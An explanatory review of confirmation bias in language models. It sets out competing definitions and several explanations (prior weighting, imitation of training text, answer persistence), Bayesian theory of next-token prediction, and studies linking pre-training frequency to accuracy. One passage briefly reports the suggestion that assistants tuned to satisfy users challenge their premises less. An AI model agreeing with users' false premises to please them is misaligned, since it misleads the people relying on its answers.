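# Confirmation Bias in Language Models and the Role of Pre-training Statistics

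## What confirmation bias would mean in a language model

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, accept or weigh evidence in a way that favours one's existing beliefs more than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it in people since 1960, and computer scientists have applied the term to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, since at least 2023. These models learn mostly from text. They are likely to repeat a phrase, fact or opinion that was common in their training material, and may still do so when a user supplies evidence against it. Such an answer does not necessarily show a bias, nor was it necessarily caused by frequent exposure in training, because several different processes can produce the same words.

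### From training text to assistant

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Developers collect a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the probabilities reflect grammar, facts and habits of style, along with the errors and prejudices of the people who wrote the text. The procedure does not reward truth as such, so a false sentence that many people write will have a high probability. In *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, an opinion article without experiments, Du (2025) argues that when one viewpoint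 dominates the text on a topic, a model will tend to reproduce it.

The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation. To produce the continuation, the program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and computes the probabilities again for the next token. All the earlier text, including the model's own words, therefore affects what comes next. Du gives this as the reason an assumption that enters a conversation early can shape replies many turns later.

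A base model is a model that has only gone through pre-training. It continues text, so if the prompt is a question, it may produce an answer, but it may equally produce more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. This includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and suitable replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more probable. Post-training can add tendencies of its own. Du suggests that a system optimised to satisfy its users may challenge their premises less often. Most experiments on confirmation bias use assistants, so a skewed answer from one of them does not by itself show that pre-training caused the skew.

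### The bias in people

Many papers on language models take their definition from *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson's (1998) review of the psychological research. Nickerson defines the bias as selectivity that people do not notice in themselves, unlike the deliberate advocacy of a defence lawyer who presents only favourable evidence. The bias also appears when people have no stake in the answer. The concept therefore does not require a wish to be right, which matters when applying it to language models.

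Three kinds of behaviour go under the name, and they can occur separately.

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) used a number game to show that people tend to test a guess with examples that fit it. He explained the problem with a medical example. Suppose a researcher thinks that a deficit of some substance in the blood, and nothing else, produces a certain symptom. Repeatedly inducing the deficit and seeing the symptom shows that the deficit is enough to produce it, but will never turn up a patient who has the symptom without the deficit, which is the case that would refute the idea. However, an example that fits a guess can still expose it as wrong if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), who adapted Wason's game for language models in *Failing to Falsify*, acknowledge later work on this point.

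People also accept favourable evidence more readily than unfavourable evidence. In one experiment that Nickerson describes, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking a school test. Those who believed that she came from a well-off home rated her performance above her grade level, while those who believed that she came from a poor home rated it below. Nickerson connects this with how people often consider only how probable an observation is if their belief is true. The observation supports the belief only if it is less probable when the belief is false. For example, a mind reader's description may impress a client because it fits them well, even though it would fit nearly anyone.

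Finally, people keep a belief after contrary evidence arrives. In another study from Nickerson's review, Peterson and DuCharme had participants watch coloured chips drawn from one of two urns. The first thirty draws favoured one urn and the next thirty favoured the other, so the evidence was even by the end. Participants still tended to favour the urn that the early draws had suggested.

Nickerson adds that confirmation bias can also affect true beliefs, by making someone more confident in a well-founded opinion than the evidence justifies. The accuracy of a model's answers is therefore not enough to show whether it has the bias.

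### One name for several findings

Papers on language models disagree about whose belief confirmation bias favors. For Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, the belief is what the model remembers from training. They had models answer questions without any documents and write out the supporting background, then showed each model that background next to a passage arguing for a different answer. They use "confirmation bias" to mean that models "often prefer the evidence consistent with their internal belief". *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) calls keeping to remembered answers "parametric bias" and suggests that some cases may be reading failures.

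In other studies, the belief is something the model has just produced. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the rise in a model's confidence when it can see its own first answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) treats the model's answer from the previous turn of a reasoning exercise as the belief, and defines the bias as how much more accurately models handle new facts that support that answer than facts that defeat it. Jhaveri and colleagues treat the model's current guess about a hidden rule as the belief, and count how many of the model's tests could contradict it.

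A third group of studies leaves the model's beliefs out of the definition. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, reason that models "lack beliefs in the human sense", and define the bias as a tendency "to amplify the framing or presuppositions of a user prompt". Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, take the same approach. In their experiment, a prompt states the user's opinion and then asks a yes-or-no question, worded either to match the opinion or to oppose it. Every opinion also appears in its negated form, so a model that always gave its own fixed view would agree with the user in exactly half the cases. The design therefore cancels out the effect of the model's own views, which Xie and colleagues set out to measure.

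The same reply can count as confirmation bias under one definition but not the other. Kim and Torr use the example of a user who asks which health risks science has proven for the flavouring MSG, although the scientific consensus is that it is safe. If a model that remembers this consensus lists ailments anyway, it shows confirmation bias in Kim and Torr's sense, but it has abandoned the fact it remembered. If it replies that there are no proven risks, it has kept to its memory and resisted the user's framing.

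Confirmation bias here has its psychological meaning, applied to the model's own expectations. A model shows it when it already rates an answer as probable and then seeks, accepts or weighs evidence in that answer's favour more than the evidence warrants. Agreeing with a user's assumption is called user-premise agreement here and belongs with the studies of advice. Judging what the evidence warrants requires a standard. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by counting as cognitive bias only systematic departures from an answer that one can compute, such as a probability or a logical consequence.

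"Belief" also has a restricted meaning here. It is the measurable probability a model gives to an answer, and implies nothing about inner experience. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measure the probability a model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question when it answers without a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the final answer). They measure the strength of the belief by how unevenly the probability is spread, using a normalised entropy that is 0 when one option has all of it and 1 when every option has the same share. They treat this as a proxy because they consider the belief itself unobservable. Raw probabilities can also differ from a model's actual accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues compared the two on 40,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, and divided the raw scores of one model, Gemma 3 12B, by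 3.3 to bring confidence and accuracy into line.

### Four explanations for one answer

One of Kim and Torr's test questions is how long to wait before reporting a missing person. The correct answer is not to wait, and the familiar wrong answer is 24 hours. Suppose a user asks an assistant this question and it replies "24 hours". The user then writes that a friend at the local police station says there is no waiting period, and asks again. The assistant answers, "You usually have to wait 24 hours."

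This could be a rational use of a learned prior, which is the probability a model assigns to an answer before it considers the decisive evidence in the prompt. Suppose the prior is 90% for the 24-hour rule and 10% for no wait, and friends of this kind are right four times in five. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, starts from odds of 9 to 1 for the 24-hour rule. The friend's remark is four times as likely if there is no wait, so the odds fall to 9 to 4, or about 69% for the 24-hour rule. The model is now much less confident in its old answer but still gives it, so it is wrong even though its reasoning is unbiased.

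If the model had ended at 85%, its prior would have moved the answer more than Bayes' rule allows. Of the four explanations, only this overweighting of the prior makes pre-training the source of a confirmation bias in the sense adopted here. The user would see the same sentence whether or not the prior was overweighted, but a better-informed friend would reveal the difference. If the friend is right 19 times in 20, the correct odds for the 24-hour rule become 9 to 19, or about 32%, and a model that still asserts the rule has given the prior too much weight.

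Through dataset imitation, a model can produce text that looks like confirmation bias without weighing any evidence, because the people who wrote its training text had the bias. That text may well contain many exchanges in which someone repeats the 24-hour rule after hearing that it is false, and a model that predicts such exchanges accurately will write what those people wrote. Huang and colleagues point out more generally that human biases pervade the text used to train models, so a model may pick up people's reasoning shortcuts along with their language.

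Under answer persistence, the model repeats "24 hours" because that answer is already in the conversation, regardless of how probable it was beforehand. If the first reply had happened to be "no wait", the second would have been "no wait" too. This resembles the human habit of keeping a belief, but it does not depend directly on what was common in training.

User-premise agreement, incidentally, would have pushed the assistant the other way, towards the friend.

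The model's output alone cannot show which explanation is correct, so experimenters have to change something and see how the answer changes. The table lists each explanation's prediction for four such changes, with everything else held equal.

| Explanation | The pattern becomes more frequent in training | The evidence in the prompt gets stronger | The content is invented | The apparent speaker changes |
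|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational use of a prior | The answer moves towards the pattern | The answer shifts by the amount Bayes' rule gives | Remembered facts drop out and the answer follows the prompt | The answer shifts only as far as the speaker's reliability justifies |
| Overweighted prior | The answer moves towards the pattern | The answer shifts, but too little | The excess shrinks, except where a familiar form of question carries a prior of its own | The learned answer holds for most speakers, even reliable ones |
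| Dataset imitation | The answer moves if the added text resembles the present context | The answer shifts as writers in such contexts would shift | Copied facts disappear, copied ways of arguing remain | The answer becomes what that kind of speaker would write, true or false |
| Answer persistence | No effect once an answer stands | The answer shifts less when the earlier answer is visible | No change | The effect may weaken if the earlier answer seems to be someone else's |

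How often a fact appears in pre-training data is, on its own, a weak test for telling the four explanations apart, because three of them predict much the same result. Xie and colleagues found that models kept their remembered answers more often when the question was about a popular entity, and cautiously suggested that those facts had appeared more often in pre-training. Even if that is right, a Bayesian reasoner that had seen a fact more often would also hold to it more firmly.

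Varying the strength of the evidence makes a test more informative, provided that the prompt states how strong the evidence is. Kumaran and colleagues tell the model that an adviser is right in, for example, 70% of cases, so they can calculate the correct shift and compare it with the actual one. They also hide the model's first answer in half of the conditions, so that answer persistence cannot affect the result there. Everyday prompts rarely include such figures. Nobody knows how far a model should trust the friend at the police station, and a model that discounts the friend's remark may be right to do so.

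Sadhu and colleagues built their exercises from made-up words such as "Kitylu", about which a model can have learned nothing. Their models still did better with supporting updates than with defeating ones, so memory of particular facts cannot explain the difference. But the measure starts from the model's own previous answer, so answer persistence could explain it. Using made-up words also doesn't rule out a style of argument copied from the training data.

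The most direct test for imitation is to change the speaker. For example, the question of how long to wait before reporting a missing person can be placed in a police leaflet and in the script of a crime drama, with the same evidence in both. A model that estimates the truth should give nearly the same answer each time, while a model that imitates may give "no wait" in the leaflet and "24 hours" in the script. Both of the imitating model's answers could be correct predictions of what each text would contain.

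## What the theory of next-word prediction implies

A model might favour common answers because its training worked as intended or because the training was imperfect. The mathematics of next-token prediction describes what a perfectly trained model would do, which provides a baseline for judging real models.

### Why training reproduces frequencies

Pre-training adjusts a model so as to lower one number, the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

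L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p.

Here p is the distribution of the training text, x is a piece of text drawn from it, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of that probability is a sum, so the loss has one term for every next-token prediction.

Suppose that a question about when to report a missing person occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "24 hours" 90 times and "no wait" 10 times. If the model gives "24 hours" the probability r, its average loss on this question is −0.9 log r − 0.1 log(1 − r). This is lowest at r = 0.9, the frequency in the text. The loss there is 0.33 (in natural logarithms), against 0.69 for an even split and 0.47 for r = 0.99. The loss is higher at 0.99 than at 0.9 because the overconfident model does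 so badly on the ten rare cases, and a probability of zero for the rare answer would make the loss infinite. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a coverage metric because a model can only score well by leaving some probability for everything that writers write.

The same holds for every context, so a model that matches the training distribution exactly has the lowest possible loss. Kalai and colleagues note that reaching this optimum would take a prohibitive amount of data, but they derive a weaker property that ordinary training should produce. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the texts it rates above some threshold, then multiplying their probabilities by some common factor, and adjusting the rest so that the total stays at 1, would lower the loss. Further training could find this adjustment. A well-trained base model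 should therefore be roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies on average. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results for OpenAI's GPT-4, whose answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

These frequencies are conditional on the context. If the training text contains many passages where a reliable source has just corrected the 24-hour rule, the loss pushes the model towards what writers put after such corrections, however common the rule is elsewhere. Minimising the loss therefore does not generally favour a common phrase when the prompt counts against it.

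### Prior odds and the weight of evidence

The effect of evidence on two rival answers is easiest to follow in odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the standard form of Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one answer is right, divided by how probable it is if the other is right. To describe a reasoner who misjudges evidence, one can multiply the log of this ratio by a weight β. Bayes' rule requires β = 1. At β = 0.5 the reasoner updates by only the square root of the ratio, and at β = 0 the reasoner ignores the evidence.

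Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1 for the familiar answer, and the prompt contains evidence that is 20 times as probable if the rare answer is right. If the evidence gets full weight, the odds become 20 to 9 for the rare answer, a probability of about 69%. If the factor of 20 is reduced to its square root, about 4.5, the odds are 4.5 to 9 and the rare answer's probability is only 33%. The table adds a weaker and a stronger piece of evidence.

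| Evidence for the rare answer | Its probability with full weight (β = 1) | Its probability at the square root (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 36% | 20% |
| 20 to 1 | 69% | 33% |
| 100 to 1 | 92% | 53% |

Both reasoners start from the same prior, and both are right to keep the familiar answer when the evidence is weak. A reasoner is therefore biased if it gives the prompt too little weight, not simply because it has a prior.

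An experimenter cannot tell from a single answer how much weight a model gives the evidence. A model that assigns the rare answer a probability of 33% may be discounting the evidence, or it may be weighing the evidence correctly after starting from prior odds of about 40 to 1 against that answer. The experimenter has to measure the prior first. Testing evidence on both sides also helps, because a model with β = 0.5 would discount support for the familiar answer too. A model that discounted only evidence against the familiar answer would have a more serious confirmation bias.

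Bigelow and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, as they added up to 128 examples of an unusual persona to its prompt. In their formula, N examples count as N raised to a power below 1. If the power were one half, 16 examples would count as 4. This resembles underweighting, but the examples may repeat some of the same information, in which case a perfect reasoner would discount them too.

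*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world and author produced the text. The relevant likelihood ratio then concerns documents, so even a model that weighs the evidence perfectly can produce dataset imitation. If people in the training text repeat the 24-hour rule half the time after a correction like the police friend's, an ideal predictor gives the rule a 50% probability, not the 32% that the more reliable friend would justify.

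### How decoding exaggerates a preference

Decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into words, can make a mild preference look like a firm one. Many systems use a setting called temperature (T). They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 this squares the probabilities, so a split of 60% to 40% becomes 0.36 to 0.16, which rescales to about 69% to 31%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which turns the same split into 100% to 0%.

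With greedy decoding, the two reasoners in the example above would always give opposite answers when the evidence is 20 to 1, and identical answers when it is 5 to 1 or 100 to 1. The output would exaggerate the discount in the first case and hide it in the other two. Counting replies at low temperature is therefore a poor way to measure how much weight a model gives to evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reading the probabilities of the answer options directly. It also rotates the order of the options so that position preferences, such as one for option A, cancel out.

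### Why common outputs have an advantage

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that training on next-word prediction affects even tasks in which probability should play no part. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is the probability of the output text, apart from the input. When an input is compatible with several outputs, this factor helps decide between them.

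Some tasks have only one correct output. The cipher rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so a coded message has a single decoding. The first factor is then zero for every other text, and P(output) should make no difference. However, McCoy and colleagues point out that a neural network is unlikely to have learned the first factor perfectly. It will give some wrong decodings a small positive value, and P(output) then raises the probability of the more common ones relative to the rest. For example, GPT-4 decoded the name "Annathon" in one sentence as "Annabeth", and its accuracy was generally lower when the correct output was improbable text.

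Under this theory, the probability of the input should matter less than the probability of the output. A rare input causes trouble only where the model needed practice with that text, while the probability of the output matters whenever the model is uncertain. The claim is only that a model's behaviour should look as if it computed the two factors separately, not that it actually does so. The analysis also leaves out instruction tuning, on the assumption that the much longer pre-training phase does more to shape a model.

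Whether the resulting errors are a bias depends on the standard. The coded message determines the correct answer, so judged by the prompt alone, any influence of P(output) is a mistake. But a model that decodes ciphers unreliably should also consider how likely each candidate text is. Suppose the evidence the model extracts from the message favours the correct decoding by 5 to 1, but the wrong decoding is 50 times as common as text. By Bayes' rule, the model should then favour the wrong decoding by 10 to 1. The argument of McCoy and colleagues thus predicts errors towards common text even if the model combines its prior with the evidence correctly, because it may have misread the evidence.

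### The latent key-task model

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) go further in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, deriving conditions under which a model follows a common association even when the prompt contains decisive evidence against it. One of their examples describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate the theory of special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The description rules out Einstein, but a model may still choose him because special relativity and Einstein often appear together.

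In their model, a prompt z activates a "key" k, which is a cue such as a word or pattern, and the key calls up a "task" t, such as a relation to look up. The probability of an answer y is a sum over all pairs of keys and tasks:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t).

Each pair of a key k and a task t has a prior π(k, t), which is the frequency of the key in the training text multiplied by how often the task goes with that key. The correct pair (k\*, t\*) leads to the correct answer y\*, here Fermi. The shortcut pair (kₛ, tₛ) leads to the wrong answer yₛ and is by definition more frequent than the correct pair.

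The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The two candidate keys and their two tasks receive nearly all the probability.
- Once the prompt has activated the two keys, the rest of it does not change their relative probability, and the same goes for the tasks.
- Each pair leads almost exclusively to its own answer, and the shortcut pair is at least as confident in its answer as the correct pair is in the right one.

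By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two pairs are their prior odds times a likelihood ratio. The second assumption sets this ratio to 1, so only the prior odds remain. By the third assumption, the probability of each answer comes almost entirely from its own pair. Dividing one by the other gives

P(yₛ | z) / P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)] ≳ 1,

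where ≳ means "at least, approximately". If the shortcut pair is nine times as common and both pairs are equally confident, the model favours Einstein by 9 to 1.

The theorem's conclusion depends mainly on the second assumption, which sets β to 0 in the earlier notation. The evidence then has no weight, so the prior determines the prediction. This assumption does not follow from the training loss. A model at the lowest possible loss would condition on the whole prompt, including the word "not", and would violate the assumption whenever that word affected what came next in the training text. The theorem therefore describes a possible failure of next-token prediction but does not establish whether training produces it.

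Hu and colleagues defend the assumption for keys that rarely appeared together in training, since the model then had little chance to learn how one affects the other. They accept that the assumption fails for keys that did appear together, and that the model may then answer correctly. This restriction is reasonable, but it fits their example poorly because negation is common in text on every subject.

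An earlier experiment gives the restricted version some support. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trained small language models on artificial data about 100 variables that influenced one another, with each sample showing only some of them. When the samples grouped closely connected variables, the models learned almost exact conditional probabilities for pairs they had seen together. For pairs that never appeared together, the worse a model's estimate was, the closer it tended to be to the variable's overall frequency, or prior. This was clearest when the samples grouped variables with little influence on each other. Models trained on samples that grouped closely connected variables did better on unseen pairs if they first generated values for the variables in between, as in a chain of thought. Prystawski and colleagues say that their theory does not explain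 why the models fall back on the prior.

A smaller weakness of the proof is that it omits the correction for considering only two tasks, on the grounds that this correction is bounded and does not depend on the prompt. The correction can still be large. Suppose the shortcut task accounts for 90% of the uses of its key, the correct task accounts for 30% of the uses of its own key, and each key is rarely used for the other task. Under the theorem, the shortcut has a threefold advantage. But when only these two tasks are considered, each key indicates its own task with near certainty, and the advantage disappears.

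Hu and colleagues also prove a version that gives evidence some weight. The prompt can multiply the prior of each pair by any factor from 1/B to B, so it can shift the odds by at most B². The shortcuts still win if their combined prior is more than B² times that of the correct pairs. With B = 2, the evidence can shift the odds at most fourfold, so shortcuts with nine times the prior of the correct pairs still win. This result is more secure, but it also holds for a perfect Bayesian, whose strong priors would also outweigh weak evidence. Showing that a model overweights its prior would require showing that B is smaller than the evidence warrants. Hu and colleagues did not measure the internal probabilities of the models they tested or the relevant frequencies in the training text, and they found that a preference for famous names could not account for the errors.

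### When a model reads its own guess as evidence

During pre-training, the text before each token comes from real documents, but in use, much of it comes from the model itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how this difference can make a model confirm its own guess, an effect known as auto-suggestive delusion.

The smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. A model learns from records of an expert who always knows where the prize is. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

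Now the model picks a box itself, at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to the record. In all its training data, whenever box 1 was opened, the prize was there. The model's probability that the prize is in box 1 therefore rises from 1/2 to 1, although a random choice is no evidence of where the prize is and the true probability is still 1/2. If it had picked box 2, it would have given box 2 a probability of 1.

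The error lies in one term of Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden arrangement, a the action and o the outcome. For an expert's action, the correct update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle term represents the evidence the action gives about the knowledge behind it. If the model chose the action without that knowledge, the action gives no such evidence, and the term should be left out. Ortega and colleagues call this treating the action as an intervention. The model can still learn from the consequences of its choice, but not from the choice itself.

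In a second example, a model becomes more confident in its choice even after evidence against it. A gambling machine has five arms. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the training data picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When a model wrongly treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that this arm is better than any given rival by 6. A loss divides those odds by 3, so they still double overall. In the three runs of twenty rounds that Ortega and colleagues print, the model settled on a wrong arm twice. When it treated its own actions as interventions, it explored more and came to favour the best arm in all three.

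In a conversation, the hidden information is whatever the writers of the training text knew when they wrote. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text, and people who name an author usually have evidence for it, so the model goes on to treat Maxwell as the author. This is one possible cause of answer persistence. Pre-training affects it mainly by making some first guesses more likely than others.

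Douglas and colleagues argue that further training on the model's own output can fix the problem, but that larger models and more data of the same kind would not, since even a perfect predictor has it. They trained a small network on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of the last five switches changed from game to game, and only the experts knew it. The network guessed these five and then predicted that the lock would open. Training it on its own games, with the failures marked, reduced its measured delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate stayed at about 17%. Post-training often uses a model's own output, so assistants may show less of this effect than base models, but the experiment did not involve a full-scale language model. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect is negligible when the rest of the text already reveals the hidden information.

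### How far real models are from the ideal

Theory does not determine how much a real model departs from the ideal predictor, or in which direction. Limited training data could cause a model to give too little weight to the evidence in a prompt, as the fallback in Prystawski and colleagues' models suggests, but it could also cause the model to give that evidence too much weight.

In an early test, Samanta and colleagues showed seven open models up to 100 flips of a biased coin and asked for the probability of heads on the next one. The correct answer after t flips with h heads is (1 + h)/(2 + t), so 7 heads in 10 flips give 67%. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became too confident and overshot the correct answer. Part of the error came from the format, because small models could respond differently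 when they saw the same flips one per turn instead of all at once.

In another coin experiment, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and attributed the remaining errors mainly to poor priors rather than faulty updating. The two studies disagree about the source of the errors, which matters here because a model that updates correctly from a poor prior has no confirmation bias.

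The wording of evidence also affects how much weight a model gives it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared nine open models on problems with an exact Bayesian solution. In models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, a summary of 64 outcomes could carry up to five times the weight of a full list of them. The largest models were no closer to the correct weight than the smallest. The same model can therefore seem to update too little or too much depending on the form of the evidence.

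Outside such artificial problems, the correct weight is harder to establish. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far 16 pieces of scientific evidence moved each model from its own starting point, which removes the effect of the prior. Qwen3 moved furthest towards the truth, by 4.37 decibels, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Claude Opus 5 moved least, by 1.39 decibels, which multiplies them by about 1.4. The models therefore weigh the same evidence very differently, but these figures don't establish which model comes closest to the correct weight.

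## Correlations between training-text frequency and answers

The theory predicts that common text has an advantage, but not how large it is in real models. To estimate it, researchers count how often a word, number or phrase occurs in training text, then check whether models handle the frequent ones better or produce them more often than they occur in that text.

### Frequent and rare numbers

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, even if one of them is more common in text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using three models from the research group EleutherAI. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI had published the models' training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, which let the researchers count how often each whole number of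 up to six digits appeared in it. They also counted how often terms such as "24" and "hours" appeared within five words of each other.

The models then had to add or multiply two numbers, one a frequent number below 100 and the other from 1 to 50. In a harder version, the symbol "#" replaced the operation, which the models had to infer from worked examples in the prompt. In other tasks, the models had to convert units, such as hours to minutes. For each task, Razeghi and colleagues subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth of the terms from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

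With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplication problems right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent in its training data, the Pile, than when it was among the rarest. On addition problems, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile. More worked examples did not always narrow the gap. When GPT-J had to infer that "#" meant addition, going from 2 examples to 16 raised its accuracy from 8% to 26% but widened the gap from 18 to 39 points. The gap disappeared only for converting decades to years, a task that just requires appending a zero and that GPT-J learned to do almost perfectly.

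Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and accept that something other than frequency could explain the accuracy gaps. Round numbers such as 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply. The way a tokenizer splits numbers also affects a model's arithmetic, as Singh and Strouse found in research cited in the *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026). An accuracy score also doesn't distinguish a model that tends to give a familiar wrong product from one that is bad at multiplying.

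### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by keeping the procedure the same and varying how probable the correct output was as text. OpenAI had not published the training text of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers estimated these probabilities with GPT-2, an older model. In the word-reversal task, for example, GPT-4 had to restore a sentence whose words were in reverse order. It succeeded when the answer was "True, he was not totally pleased with the paintings", but not when the answer was "True, not was totally he pleased with the paintings".

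The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five tasks. Pig Latin is a children's code that turns "but" into "utbay". In article swapping, each "a", "an" or "the" has changed places with the word after it, and the model has to move it back.

| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the cipher rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
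| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Forming a word from first letters | 76% | 67% |

The difference is largest in article swapping, but it is also hardest to interpret there, because a sentence with an unlikely answer also looks unlikely before the swap. McCoy and colleagues took further experiments to suggest that the likelihood of the answer mattered more than that of the input. The first-letter task was more tightly controlled. Every input and output word had seven letters and two tokens, and the input words were all common, so only the commonness of the answer varied. Accuracy still differed between common and rare answers, by 9 percentage points for GPT-4 and 21 for GPT-3.5.

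Counting showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string but also answered 30 for a string of 29. Larger numbers are both rarer and harder to count to, so to separate these effects, McCoy and colleagues looked at numbers that are at least twice as common in web text as the numbers within two of them. Both models were much more accurate when the correct count was one of these common numbers than when it was a neighbouring one.

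The probability of the input had less influence than the probability of the output. Rot-13 is useful for comparing the two because shifting by 13 in a 26-letter alphabet both encodes and decodes a message. GPT-4 got 51% right when it turned gibberish into likely sentences, but only 21% when it turned likely sentences into gibberish. Since the operation is identical in both directions, the difference must come from the text.

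### Reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated four of the tasks with a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024 and trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought. The model often did better than earlier ones, but its accuracy on shift ciphers, which include rot-13, still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

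The o1 model's accuracy depended less on how common a task was than its predecessors' accuracy did. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions far less often. o1 did about equally well on both, but a gap appeared when the researchers made the task harder by using only words that begin with "i".

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length, which provided a measure of difficulty besides accuracy. On all four tasks, o1 tended to write more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also wrote far more when forming words from second letters than from first letters, although it got at least 99.9% right on both. Accuracy can therefore hide an effect of frequency when a model gets nearly every answer right.

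It is unclear whether the effect persists in the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which are much more capable than o1 preview. The closest evidence, from the decryption test *CipherBank* (2025), is indirect. Ordinary chat models tended to make fluent errors with the wrong structure, while o1 and DeepSeek-R1 kept more of the original pattern. This suggests that written reasoning helps a model follow the evidence more closely, but the test was not designed to compare likely and unlikely answers.

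### Lack of skill or a pull towards the familiar

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, describes many weaknesses of language models as learned patterns that the models extend either too far or not far enough. Both errors can lower accuracy on rare items. A model that can multiply by 24 but not by 23 hasn't extended a skill far enough. A model that writes a familiar phrase where a rare one belongs has extended a pattern too far, and only this second kind of error resembles confirmation bias.

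Birthdays are a clear case of missing knowledge. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often in web text and for 23% of those mentioned least often. For the cyclist Jacques Hanegraaf, it gave 16 November 1960 instead of 14 December 1960. The wrong date is not noticeably more familiar than the right one, so nothing suggests that familiarity caused the error.

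Errors are stronger evidence when they go in a predicted direction. McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences, replaced one word in each with a similar but implausible one, and encoded the result in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", "otters" as "others", and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". Both models tested wrote the familiar word more often than the correct one. A model that misread letters at random would usually produce non-words such as "owb", so these errors show that the likelihood of the text influenced the decoding.

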